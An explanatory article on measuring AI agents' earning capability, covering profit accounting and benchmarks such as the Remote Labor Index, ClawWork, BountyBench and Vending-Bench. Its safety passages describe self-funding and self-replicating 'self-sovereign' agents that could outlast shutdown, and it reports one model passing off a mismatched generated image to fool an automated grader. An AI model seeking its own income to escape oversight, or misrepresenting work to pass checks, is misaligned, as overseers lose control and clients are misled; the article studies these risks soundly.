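# Measuring How Much Money Autonomous AI Agents Can Earn

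## What earning capability means and how income is counted

An AI agent's earning capability is the income it can generate with a stated set of tools, accounts, capital, time and human help. Some researchers measure it by pricing tasks and adding up the prices of the ones an agent completes. Others have an agent run a simulated business, or give it real money and let it sell to real people. The results are hard to compare because definitions of earnings range from the list price of finished work to the profit left after all expenses, and because people do much more of the preparation in some evaluations than in others.

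### Agents, scaffolds and tokens

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text and that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory of the previous prompt and cannot send an email or change a price. An agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and using tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Tools are functions outside the model, such as web search, a database or a payment service.

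The scaffold is the software that turns the model's output into actions. It gives the model its instructions, its tools and some form of memory, and sometimes other agents to work with. For example, when an agent that runs a shop raises the price of a drink, the model outputs a structured line of text requesting the change. The scaffold reads that line, passes the new price to the checkout system, and adds the result to the text that the model receives at the next step. Definitions of the term vary. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, uses "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that runs this loop, but notes that many developers use the words differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude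 models, treats the two as synonyms. This broader sense is more useful for questions about income.

According to Anthropic's guide, a test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together, which applies to every figure in this field. The scaffold can make a large difference. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared agents on a standard set of software-repair tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the tasks had become too easy to show a difference.

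The inference cost is the total cost of running the model. Companies that host models usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that in English averages about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. They charge different rates for input, the text the model reads, and output, the text it writes. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it as output even though it doesn't appear in the answer. As OpenAI warns, a low price per token does not guarantee a low total, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and write different amounts of text to finish the same job.

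A model therefore has no single earning capability. How much it can earn depends on its scaffold, its starting capital, the time allowed, what the rules permit, and its provisioning, meaning the accounts, identity documents, money and software that people set up before the agent starts. An agent with $500 and a working payment account may sell something within a week, but the same agent without the account cannot take a payment.

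A loss is weak evidence about what the model could earn with better software. After Project Vend, a 2025 trial in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, the company attributed many of the shop's mistakes to missing tools and loose instructions. A profit may overstate what the model can earn on its own, since people may have provided something hard to get, such as a supplier, a list of customers or a legal identity.

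### Why researchers measure it

One reason to measure earnings is economic. A conventional benchmark reports the share of questions or tasks a model gets right, but a company can't easily tell what an extra five percentage points would be worth. Running a business combines many small decisions about stock, prices and customers over a long period into a result measured in money. In its account of the shop, Anthropic argued that the usefulness of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human intervention. It added that companies could adopt an imperfect agent if it were competitive with human performance at a lower cost in some cases. Judging that requires the agent's running costs and a human baseline, which is the result a person gets with the same task, capital, tools and time.

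Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made an early public proposal in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). He thought that the original Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, had almost been passed and was uninformative about what AI could do in the world. He proposed instead asking an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The agent would research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person would still approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. Suleyman guessed that something like this could be as little as two years away, and called for a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone tried it live. In January 2026, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, he repeated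 the challenge and added the word "legally", as Agarwal (2026) reported in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*.

The 2023 wording of the test leaves open whether sales or profit should count, and a retailer can "make" $1 million in sales while losing money on every item. The later wording, in which the agent turns one sum into another, suggests that the final balance counts. A single attempt is also weak evidence of skill. An agent that staked the whole $100,000 on a fair bet paying ten times the stake would pass one time in ten, and with ten such agents, the chance of at least one passing would be about 65%. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations recommends several trials of each task because the same agent behaves differently from run to run.

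The other reason for measuring income is safety. Whoever pays for the computers an agent runs on can usually stop it by no longer paying, but that check disappears if the agent covers its own bills. Anthropic gave this as part of the purpose of its shop trial. It called an AI that could earn its own money without human involvement, and could also upgrade itself, "a striking new actor in economic and political life". It also named a more immediate danger, that people with harmful aims could use money-making agents to finance their activities.

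*Vending-Bench* (2025), which introduced a simulated vending-machine business, describes the ability to acquire capital and manage resources as essential to many valuable applications of AI and necessary in many of the scenarios in which AI poses risks. This puts evaluators in an awkward position, because developers who train their systems to do well on such a benchmark may advance the ability that safety researchers wanted to watch.

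### Early tests and the self-sovereign agent

Safety researchers proposed testing whether AI systems could earn money before anyone had a model run a shop. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine kinds of dangerous capability that developers should test for. One is self-proliferation, the ability of an AI system to spread beyond its developer's control, which could include generating revenue independently, buying cloud computing with the proceeds and operating many other AI systems. The first measurements showed little of this ability. Google DeepMind's technical report on one of its open models, *Gemma 2* (2024), found that the model completed more intermediate steps than an older system but could not finish even the easiest of the full challenges. In an early attempt to quantify human help, the evaluators also measured how much information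 a human expert would have to supply for the model to complete each challenge.

Later models did much better. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four components, one of which is obtaining money or computing power. On a subset of these tests, the best model of early 2023 scored below 5% and two models of summer 2025 scored above 60%, according to the institute's trends report. The models were strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and weakest at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. All the tasks were simplified, and many used imitations of outside services. The institute cautioned that a model that fails the components probably cannot self-replicate, but one that passes them may still fail when it has to carry them out in sequence, undetected, against real defences.

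That asymmetry bears on the fullest statement of the worry, from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources for its own operation, and that plans and acts without continuing human participation. They describe four levels on the way there:

1. A tool-assisted agent depends on a sponsor for its accounts, computing power and means of payment. Anyone who revokes these ends its operation.
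2. An economically self-sustained agent holds its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs.
3. A replication-persistent agent can start new copies of itself on other machines faster than others can shut them down.
4. A fully self-sovereign agent can also revise its own strategies and code as platforms and markets change.

Earning capability decides the step from the first level to the second. Qu and colleagues express the threshold as a break-even condition over a chosen period, such as a day or a week:

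*expected revenue ≥ inference + external tools + cloud computing and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts and retries*

An agent that crossed that line could still be controlled. At the second level it runs on a particular host or through an account tied to somebody's identity, and whoever controls the host can switch it off, however much money it has. Income is one of several requirements for the outcome that worries safety researchers, and it is among the easier ones to measure.

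Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term because the parts already exist: digital wallets that a program can control, cloud services that accept cryptocurrency, and agents that do paid work. By the UK AI Security Institute's reasoning, the existence of these parts does not show that anyone can make them work together, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions. Their main figure on this point, a 2.5% success rate on a benchmark of freelance projects called the Remote Labor Index, is already out of date. Anthropic now reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Both figures are rates of acceptable work and do not include the cost of the attempts or the effort of finding a client.

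A smaller example in the same paper shows why costs matter. One developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. Qu and colleagues give no running cost for this agent, but they mention another system whose developer quotes about one dollar per hour of operation. An agent running around the clock at that rate would spend $168 a week, leaving $32 of the $200 before other expenses, and at twice that rate it would lose money.

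Sceptics can object that self-sufficiency is too hard because an agent's costs may exceed anything it can earn without a sponsor. Qu and colleagues accept this for the near term, but they argue that an agent could support itself with one narrow line of work, need not be profitable all the time, and has more lines of work to choose from as inference prices fall. This is reasonable, but a niche that one agent can exploit cheaply is open to others, and competition would tend to push down the price of the work. Sceptics can also object that cloud companies and governments could block such agents. Qu and colleagues respond that central control would make the agents rarer without ruling them out, and that even a few could do disproportionate harm if they were hard to shut down. Settling the matter requires measuring both revenue and cost, but Qu and colleagues complain that comprehensive benchmarks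 rarely record the two together.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) puts a price on each action an agent can take and gives the agent a budget, so the best course of action depends on how good the evidence is and how much money remains. The benchmark records whether the agent was correct and how much it spent, but not revenue.

### From list price to full-cost profit

Four measures cover most of what people mean when they report that an agent earned a certain sum. Notional value is the price attached to the work that the agent completed, whether or not anyone paid it. Revenue is the money received from customers, after refunds. The two kinds of profit follow by subtraction:

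*notional value = sum of the prices attached to completed tasks*

*revenue = customer payments − refunds*

*cash profit = revenue − spending from the agent's business account*

*full-cost profit = cash profit − inference cost − cost of human labour*

The operator often pays for inference separately, so the cost of inference appears only in the last line. If the agent pays for its own inference from the business account, that cost has already been deducted from cash profit, and subtracting it again would count it twice.

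These figures can differ widely. In an invented example, an agent builds websites for small businesses. Over a month it completes work worth $900 at freelance list prices. Customers pay $400, and the agent later refunds $50 to one of them. The agent spends $300 on advertising and $60 on fees from its business account. Its operator pays $250 for inference, and an employee spends time worth $120 setting up accounts and handling a complaint.

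| Measure | Calculation | What the agent "earned" |
|---|---|---|
| Notional value | Price of completed work | $900 |
| Payments before refunds | Money received | $400 |
| Revenue | $400 − $50 | $350 |
| Cash profit | $350 − $300 − $60 | −$10 |
| Cash profit after inference | −$10 − $250 | −$260 |
| Full-cost profit | −$260 − $120 | −$380 |

Every row describes the same month. The figure drops from $900 to $400 because customers did not pay the listed price for all the work the agent could do. Most of the next drop comes from advertising, on which the agent spent $300 to bring in $350. By the last three measures, the agent would have done better by doing nothing. Careful evaluations include this "null strategy" as a control.

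The right measure depends on the purpose. A company considering replacing a contractor should compare the full-cost figure with the contractor's. For the safety question, the loss of $260 comes closer to what the agent would face alone, but neither subtracting the employee's $120 nor leaving it out shows whether the agent could have earned the money without the employee. If the employee spent that time opening the payment account, an agent working alone would have received no payments, rather than saving $120. A safety evaluation therefore needs to record what people did as well as the cost of their time.

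The ledger also shows a gap in the break-even condition that Qu and colleagues propose. Their five cost terms omit advertising and goods bought for resale. If the $60 of fees counts as transaction cost, the venture has $310 of listed costs against $350 of revenue, so it passes the test by $40 in a month when it lost $260 before any human labour. They intend the sum to represent total operating cost, so the gap is easy to fix by including the cost of whatever the business must buy to make its sales.

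Inference cost is the least stable entry. At the list prices for Claude Fable 5.2, $250 would pay for 20 million input tokens and 2.25 million output tokens. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the same usage would have cost $312.50 and increased the loss by $62.50. Discounts for repeated text can matter even more. An agent rereads much of the same history at every step, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for input stored from earlier requests. If 18 million of the 20 million input tokens had qualified, the $250 bill would have been roughly $110. If an evaluation publishes token counts as well as dollars, readers can recalculate the profit when prices change.

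The length of the trial also affects measured profit. Setting up accounts is mostly a one-time expense, so it reduces average monthly profit more in a one-month trial than in a year-long one. Advertising may bring in customers after the trial has ended. A business that holds goods must value its unsold stock at the end of the trial, and a generous valuation can turn a reported loss into a gain.

### Price lists, simulated markets and real buyers

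The source of the income determines which of these measures an evaluation can report. The simplest source is a price list. Researchers take tasks with known prices, often sums that clients once paid to human workers, and credit the agent with the price whenever its work passes a check. This method costs little to repeat and tests whether the agent can do the kind of work people pay for. But the total is notional value, because the agent does not have to find a client, agree on a fee or collect payment.

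In a simulated market such as *Vending-Bench*, a program simulates the customers and sometimes the suppliers and competitors. The agent sets prices and sales respond to them, so researchers can measure revenue and cash profit in simulated dollars. They can also run the same business many times to separate skill from luck. The results depend on the designers' assumptions about demand. Full-cost profit is also hard to calculate because inference is paid for in real dollars. Subtracting that cost from simulated revenue makes sense only if the simulated prices and sales volumes resemble those of a real business.

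An evaluation with real buyers, who spend their own money, can report every measure in the ledger. Such trials are slow, and researchers can seldom repeat one under the same conditions. The buyers may also differ from those in an ordinary market. Project Vend sold mainly to Anthropic's own employees, whom the company described as not entirely typical customers and who immediately tried to make the shopkeeper misbehave. Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran the trial with Anthropic, acted as the wholesaler without the agent being aware of it. The payments were still real, and an employee's purchase for amusement counts as revenue in the same way as a purchase by a stranger who wanted the product.

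## Benchmarks that pay for completed tasks

To build a benchmark that prices each task, researchers collect jobs that people did for money and record what each one paid. They give the agent the client's written instructions and the files the human worker had at the start. The agent works alone and hands in a result, which a grader checks against a standard, such as the human worker's result or a set of software tests. The researchers add the job's price to the agent's total only if the result passes. This total is notional because nobody actually pays the agent.

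In 2026, agents attempted a jewellery job from the Remote Labor Index. The client wanted to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of its emerald-cut one. Each agent received a reference photo and a table of specifications, and had to return a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs were crude and a client would not have accepted the work. The job added nothing to the agent's total earnings, because the benchmark gives no partial credit.

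### Software jobs in SWE-Lancer

OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, an early benchmark of this kind, in February 2025 (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*). It contains more than 1,400 software jobs that had paid a total of $1 million on the freelancing website Upwork. In the independent tasks, the agent writes code for jobs ranging from a $50 bug fix to a $32,000 feature. In the managerial tasks, it chooses among competing proposals for solving a problem.

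The researchers grade the independent tasks with end-to-end tests, which operate the whole program much as a user would. Experienced engineers checked these tests three times. For the managerial tasks, the correct answer is the proposal that the original manager chose.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of the time, passed 26.2% of the independent tasks and 44.9% of the managerial ones. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) puts the corresponding earnings at about $403,000. Part of that sum came from the managerial tasks, in which the agent chooses between other people's plans. An agent choosing at random would sometimes be right, so random choice is a better baseline for these tasks than the null strategy.

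These results are now mainly of historical interest. In July 2025, OpenAI changed the dataset so that agents no longer needed an internet connection during the test, which had been a main cause of varying scores. Earnings totals from the original version are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones, even though the stated total value of the work is the same.

### What the Remote Labor Index contains

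Software is only a small part of freelance work, and AI models learned to do it relatively early. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted a broader sample for *Remote Labor Index*. Their team came mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that provides data and evaluations for AI developers. They gathered 240 projects in 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. The projects took people more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991 in total.

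Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The benchmark instead uses the price of the original job, which averaged about $600 per project. The median was only $200, so a few expensive projects make up a large part of the total. Projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours.

The freelancers reported these prices and times themselves. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that the reported hours may be biased, though they are somewhat reassured by how closely the hours track the pay. The prices date from when the freelancers did the work, which in most known cases was within the previous five years, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust them for inflation.

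The selection leaves out a good deal of remote work and leans towards work that a grader can see or hear. The researchers began with Upwork's 64 categories and removed those that required physical labour, took time to show results (such as improving a website's search ranking), or produced work that graders could not easily inspect in a web browser. They also excluded projects that involve dealing with a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management.

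### How people grade the projects

Human graders read the brief, open the files and compare the agent's work with the professional's. They judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Three graders therefore judge each project as a whole, and the majority decides. An evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, with a limit of 20.

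The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the early work failed. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers audited every piece of AI work that the graders had passed, to guard against the more damaging error of passing work that should have failed. They expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work, but think more experienced graders and longer evaluations could offset this.

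The early failures were often obvious. Graders found incomplete work in 35.7% of submissions and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent returned an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and building interactive charts from data.

### Automation rate and dollars earned

The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the graders judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Every project counts equally. The researchers also report dollars earned, the total price of the projects the agent passed. The first results, from October 2025, show how much the two scores can differ. The number of projects in the table is calculated from the automation rate.

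| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | Dollars earned | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 0.1% |

Manus, a commercial agent, passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the available money. Its six successes were worth $287 each on average, less than half the average price in the benchmark. GPT-5 passed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned $322 more. With so few successes, one expensive project could have changed the ranking by earnings, so the automation rate is a steadier measure of skill. The dollar figure is still needed to assess income, because an agent that can complete only low-priced projects will earn less than its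 automation rate suggests.

### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

In February 2026, the best automation rate was still only about 4%. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of two other new models, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and reports an automation rate of 41.3% for the model. That is about twice the rate of the next models in the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Scale Labs, the Scale AI group that runs the human grading, lists matching scores for those two models on its leaderboard.

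A score of 41.3% on 240 projects is 99 passes. If the projects were a random sample of similar freelance work, the margin of error would be about plus or minus six percentage points. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, so their order means little, but the gap between either of them and Fable 5.2 is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the rise came from better scaffolds. Brand and Burnham report that the first evaluations gave agents one hour for projects that took people days, and a computer with little of the relevant software installed. The Center for AI Safety later allowed up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where the task needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision.

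The models themselves also improved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the researchers had extended the time limit and installed more software. The three models in the July comparison all used the newer set-up, but their scores ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%. That comparison was not quite equal, because Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the others $50. The Center for AI Safety raised Fable 5's limit because the model cost more per token and would otherwise have run out of money on many projects.

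Those budgets matter for profit because an agent also has to pay for its failed attempts. At a 15.8% pass rate and an average price of $600, an agent takes in about $95 for each project it attempts. Fable 5 would have lost money if it had spent its full $150 every time, but it spent less than that on many projects. At a 41.3% pass rate, an agent could spend about $248 per attempt and break even, if the projects it passes are of average value. If they were worth only $287 each, as Manus's were, it could spend only about $118.

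The same uncertainty applies to converting the newest score into dollars, since the July and November results include automation rates but no dollar total. Passing 99 projects would be worth about $59,000 at the average price and about $28,000 at Manus's average. The true figure could be closer to $59,000, because agents in the July results did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and longer projects tend to pay more.

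### ClawWork and the problem of automated grading

*ClawWork* makes the setup more like a business by charging agents for their own inference. Each agent starts with $10, pays for every token it generates, and is eliminated if it runs out of money. It earns more by completing professional tasks, and each day it can choose to work or learn.

ClawWork's tasks come from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark covering a wide range of office work. OpenAI picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. ClawWork uses 220 tasks across the 44 occupations, the same number that OpenAI made public.

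Unlike the jobs in SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index, these tasks have no historical price, so ClawWork calculates one:

*payment = quality score × estimated hours × official hourly wage for the occupation*

*change in balance = payment − token costs*

Suppose a task would take a person seven hours in an occupation that pays $40 an hour. Perfect work earns the agent $280. Work with a quality score of 0.8 earns $224, and if the agent spent $2 on tokens, its balance rises by $222. The $40 is the official wage for employees in the occupation, and nobody has ever paid $280 for that particular task, so the agent's earnings are notional and one step further removed from a sale.

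The top agent on the leaderboard, which paired the model Qwen3.5-Plus with a system called ATIC, started with $10 and finished with $19,915.68. Its recorded income was $19,914.38, which implies that it spent only $8.70 on tokens. Two others in the top five also spent less than $10 in total. These agents could have failed every task and still had money left, so the threat of bankruptcy put little pressure on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview spent about $106, which was still less than 1% of its income.

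With costs this low, the final balance depends almost entirely on the quality score and the supply of tasks. A language model assigns the quality score, and a test by the Center for AI Safety suggests that such graders can be far too generous. The center built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched the human pass rate on earlier models, about 3%. On two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.25% and 8.33%. If the projects were of similar value, an earnings total based on the judge would have been more than twice what it should have been.

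For example, GPT-5.5 submitted a bathroom design with an attractive picture made by an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it. A grader can notice the deception only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which current AI judges do unreliably. The AI judge still ranked the agents in roughly the right order, so an automated grader can be useful for comparing agents even when its dollar totals are wrong.

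The error may be smaller in ClawWork, because an AI model can read a spreadsheet or a report more easily than it can inspect a 3D model. OpenAI found that its automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, but it still advised against fully replacing the experts with the grader.

The formula also gives credit for work that might earn nothing in a real sale. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged a quality score of 43.3% and still finished with $15,661.71. A client does not usually pay 43% of the fee for a legal memo that is 43% right, and may have to pay someone else to redo it. The same memo would fail in the Remote Labor Index.

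ClawWork also always has a new task available at the full professional wage, so the agent never has to look for customers. In a real market, getting enough paid work is harder than doing it well, and a freelancer with the same skill but work for only one day in five would earn a fifth as much. Income in ClawWork itself depends on both the amount and the quality of the work an agent completes. An agent listed as ATIC-DEEPSEEK had the highest average quality of the top five on the leaderboard, 66.8%, but the lowest balance, $10,877.01, presumably because it completed fewer or lower-paid tasks.

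### Security rewards in BountyBench

Many organisations run bug bounty programs, which offer rewards that any outside researcher can claim by reporting or fixing security flaws in software. *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, is a benchmark built from 40 such rewards, ranging from $10 to $30,485, in 25 real software systems. Because the organisations have already said what they will pay for, completing one of these tasks is closer to making a sale than it is in most benchmarks.

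The researchers tested five agents on finding flaws and on repairing flaws that they described to the agents. They recorded the value of the rewards for successful work and how much each agent spent on tokens.

| Agent | Rewards for repairs | Token cost of repairs | Rewards for finding flaws | Token cost of finding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI | $14,422 | $20.99 | $2,400 | $70.07 |
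| Claude Code | $13,862 | $82.19 | $1,350 | $185.30 |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $11,285 | $66.30 | $1,025 | $202.78 |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | $4,420 | $29.08 | $0 | $43.82 |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | $3,832 | $36.77 | $1,080 | $66.42 |

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, repaired 90% of the flaws when it knew what to fix, but found only 5% of them unaided. When it had to find the flaws itself, its rewards fell from $14,422 to $2,400 and its token costs more than tripled. The custom agent based on GPT-4.1 found nothing and would have done better with the null strategy. Telling the agents the general type of flaw to look for also helped, raising the combined value of what they found from $5,855 to $10,275. Finding the flaw is the hardest part of this work and provides much of its value, and a benchmark that tells the agent what to fix doesn't test it.

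Zhang and colleagues also report a combined total of $47,821 for repairs by all five agents. No one could have collected that sum, because several agents often repaired the same flaw and a program would normally pay for it only once. Even the individual totals are hypothetical, because all 40 rewards had already gone to the people who first did the work. To earn a bounty today, an agent has to find an unreported flaw before human researchers and other agents do.

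### From completed tasks to income

Acceptable work is only one of the things an agent needs in order to be paid. A rough formula for one attempt to win a job is:

*expected income = price × chance that the client hires the agent × chance that the client accepts the work × chance that the client pays − costs*

The benchmarks measure the chance that the client accepts the work and treat hiring and payment as certain. If an agent with a 41.3% acceptance rate applies for $200 jobs, one client in ten hires it, and 95% of satisfied clients pay (the hiring and payment rates are invented), it can expect $7.85 per application before costs. The benchmark would credit it with an average of $82.60 per job. An agent can therefore score well on completed tasks and still earn very little.

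Good reviews also help a human freelancer find the next job, and an agent that fails more than half its projects would soon have bad ones. Benchmarks leave out this effect because they treat each project separately, and they penalize terrible work no more than work that narrowly fails.

Some of the missing steps could help the agent. In the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, the agent reads the brief, delivers once and receives a grade. Brand and Burnham point out that people usually clarify what the client wants and revise after feedback. If the client had been able to ask for better prongs on the ring, the agent might have fixed them and made the sale. A real agent could also refuse work it does badly, as a freelancer who is good at logos can choose to sell only logos. The Remote Labor Index averages over everything from floor plans to music, so its overall automation rate may understate the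 quality of the work that an agent with one strong specialty would offer.

Real jobs are also messier than the benchmark versions. The brief and files contain everything the agent needs and usually little else, whereas an employee has to find the right information among unrelated documents and know the company's policies. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that if agents score highly, people will delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking. They don't expect high scores to mean that agents will replace whole jobs.

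Tests inside Epoch AI, the research group where Burnham works, support this caution. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and research planning, and graded them by the standard Epoch expects of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two in its title, met Epoch's standard for an employee. One research organisation is a small sample of the economy, but the result covers the model that passed 41.3% of the freelance projects. An employer wants reliable work across a whole set of duties, which is harder than passing some of a set of separate projects.

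Prices are the other weak link, since competition among cheap agents would push them below what a person once received. Mazeika and colleagues include a measure of this effect, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each one:

*autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lowest successful cost for each project ÷ sum of the human prices)*

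Suppose two projects cost $200 and $600 when people do them, and an agent completes the first for $20 but fails the second. The cheapest way to get both done now costs $620 rather than $800, so autoflation is 22.5%. The agent's score in dollars earned is $200. If several agents can do the first project for $20, none is likely to get $200 for it for long, and most of the saving goes to the client. The historical price becomes a worse guide to what an agent could charge as agents get better and cheaper.

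Autoflation overstates the saving because its formula counts only the cost of successful attempts, while a real buyer would also pay for failed attempts and for someone to check which ones succeeded. It also describes a possible fall in cost, and the market may respond in other ways. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. These findings are compatible with lower prices for a logo or a short report, since clients may be spending what they save on bigger projects. They suggest that cheaper work can create new demand, and an agent that could do the new work might earn from it.

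### Why fixed tasks remain useful

Unlike a real market, these benchmarks give every agent the same brief, files and standard, which makes them good for comparing agents. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is informative because the projects and the professionals' work stayed the same while the models and scaffolds changed. If each model had looked for its own clients, a higher income might have come from a generous customer or a busy month.

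The fixed prices also make agents easier to compare, much as a constant basket of goods helps statisticians track inflation. An agent that completes $50,000 worth of the projects can do more of this work than one that completes $5,000 worth, even if neither could sell it for that much. Failures are also easier to interpret than in a market. Researchers can open the file and see whether the agent produced a bad floor plan, whereas an agent that sells nothing in a real trial may have had a bad product, a poor advertisement or bad luck.

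Scores can become less comparable over time once tasks and solutions are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Hong and colleagues list this training and the tendency to choose tasks that are easy to grade among the reasons benchmark scores can overstate practical usefulness. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private and block websites where some of the human work appears. They also continue to use human graders, which makes each evaluation slower and more expensive but means a pass in late 2026 should require roughly the same quality as a pass in 2025.

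## Simulated businesses

In a simulated business, an agent has to choose what to sell, find suppliers and keep enough cash for next week's order, none of which it has to do when completing priced tasks. A program simulates the customers and suppliers, and the agent's income depends on its decisions over months of simulated time. Andon Labs designed the best-known example, a simulated vending machine business, and has tested more than 60 models on the current version.

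### The daily loop and the demand model

In the original *Vending-Bench*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one machine with twelve slots. Each morning it receives a list of what customers bought and a notice of any new email. It can search the web, write to wholesalers, and check its stock and bank balance. A second agent stands in for a human worker, filling the machine, collecting the cash and changing prices on request. Each tool use moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can skip to the next morning.

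To buy stock, the agent looks up real wholesalers and emails them. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the replies using web search results about each company. An order has to include the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge, and the goods arrive a few days later. The agent can see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has to save anything older in notes or a database.

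A program calculates sales once a day in five steps:

1. GPT-4o gives each product a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. The program stores these values and reuses them.
2. The program works out how far the agent's price is from the reference price, as a percentage, and combines this with the elasticity to get a factor that multiplies base sales.
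3. It multiplies the result by factors for the day of the week, the month and the weather.
4. It adjusts for variety. A good range of products raises sales, and too many options reduce them by up to half.
5. It adds random noise, rounds the result, and keeps it between zero and the number of items available.

Before the rounding and the limits, the calculation is roughly:

*sales = base sales × price factor × weekday factor × month factor × weather factor × variety factor + noise*

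Suppose a drink has base sales of 10 a day and a reference price of $2, and a 10% price increase cuts its sales by 20%. At $2.20, the price factor is 0.8. On a sunny Saturday in June, with invented factors of 1.3 for the day, 1.1 for the month and 1.1 for the weather, the machine would sell about 13. On a rainy Monday in February, with factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, it would sell about 5. If the agent had stocked only nine drinks for the Saturday, it would lose about four sales.

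### The human baseline and the early breakdowns

Andon Labs had one person play for five hours through a chat interface, with the same tools as the models and no prior knowledge of the task. The person reached day 67 with a net worth of $844.05, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86. The other seven models did worse than the person. Part of Sonnet's lead came from selling for longer, until day 102 on average.

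Much of this wealth was unsold stock. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In its richest run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, even though there were already some in storage.

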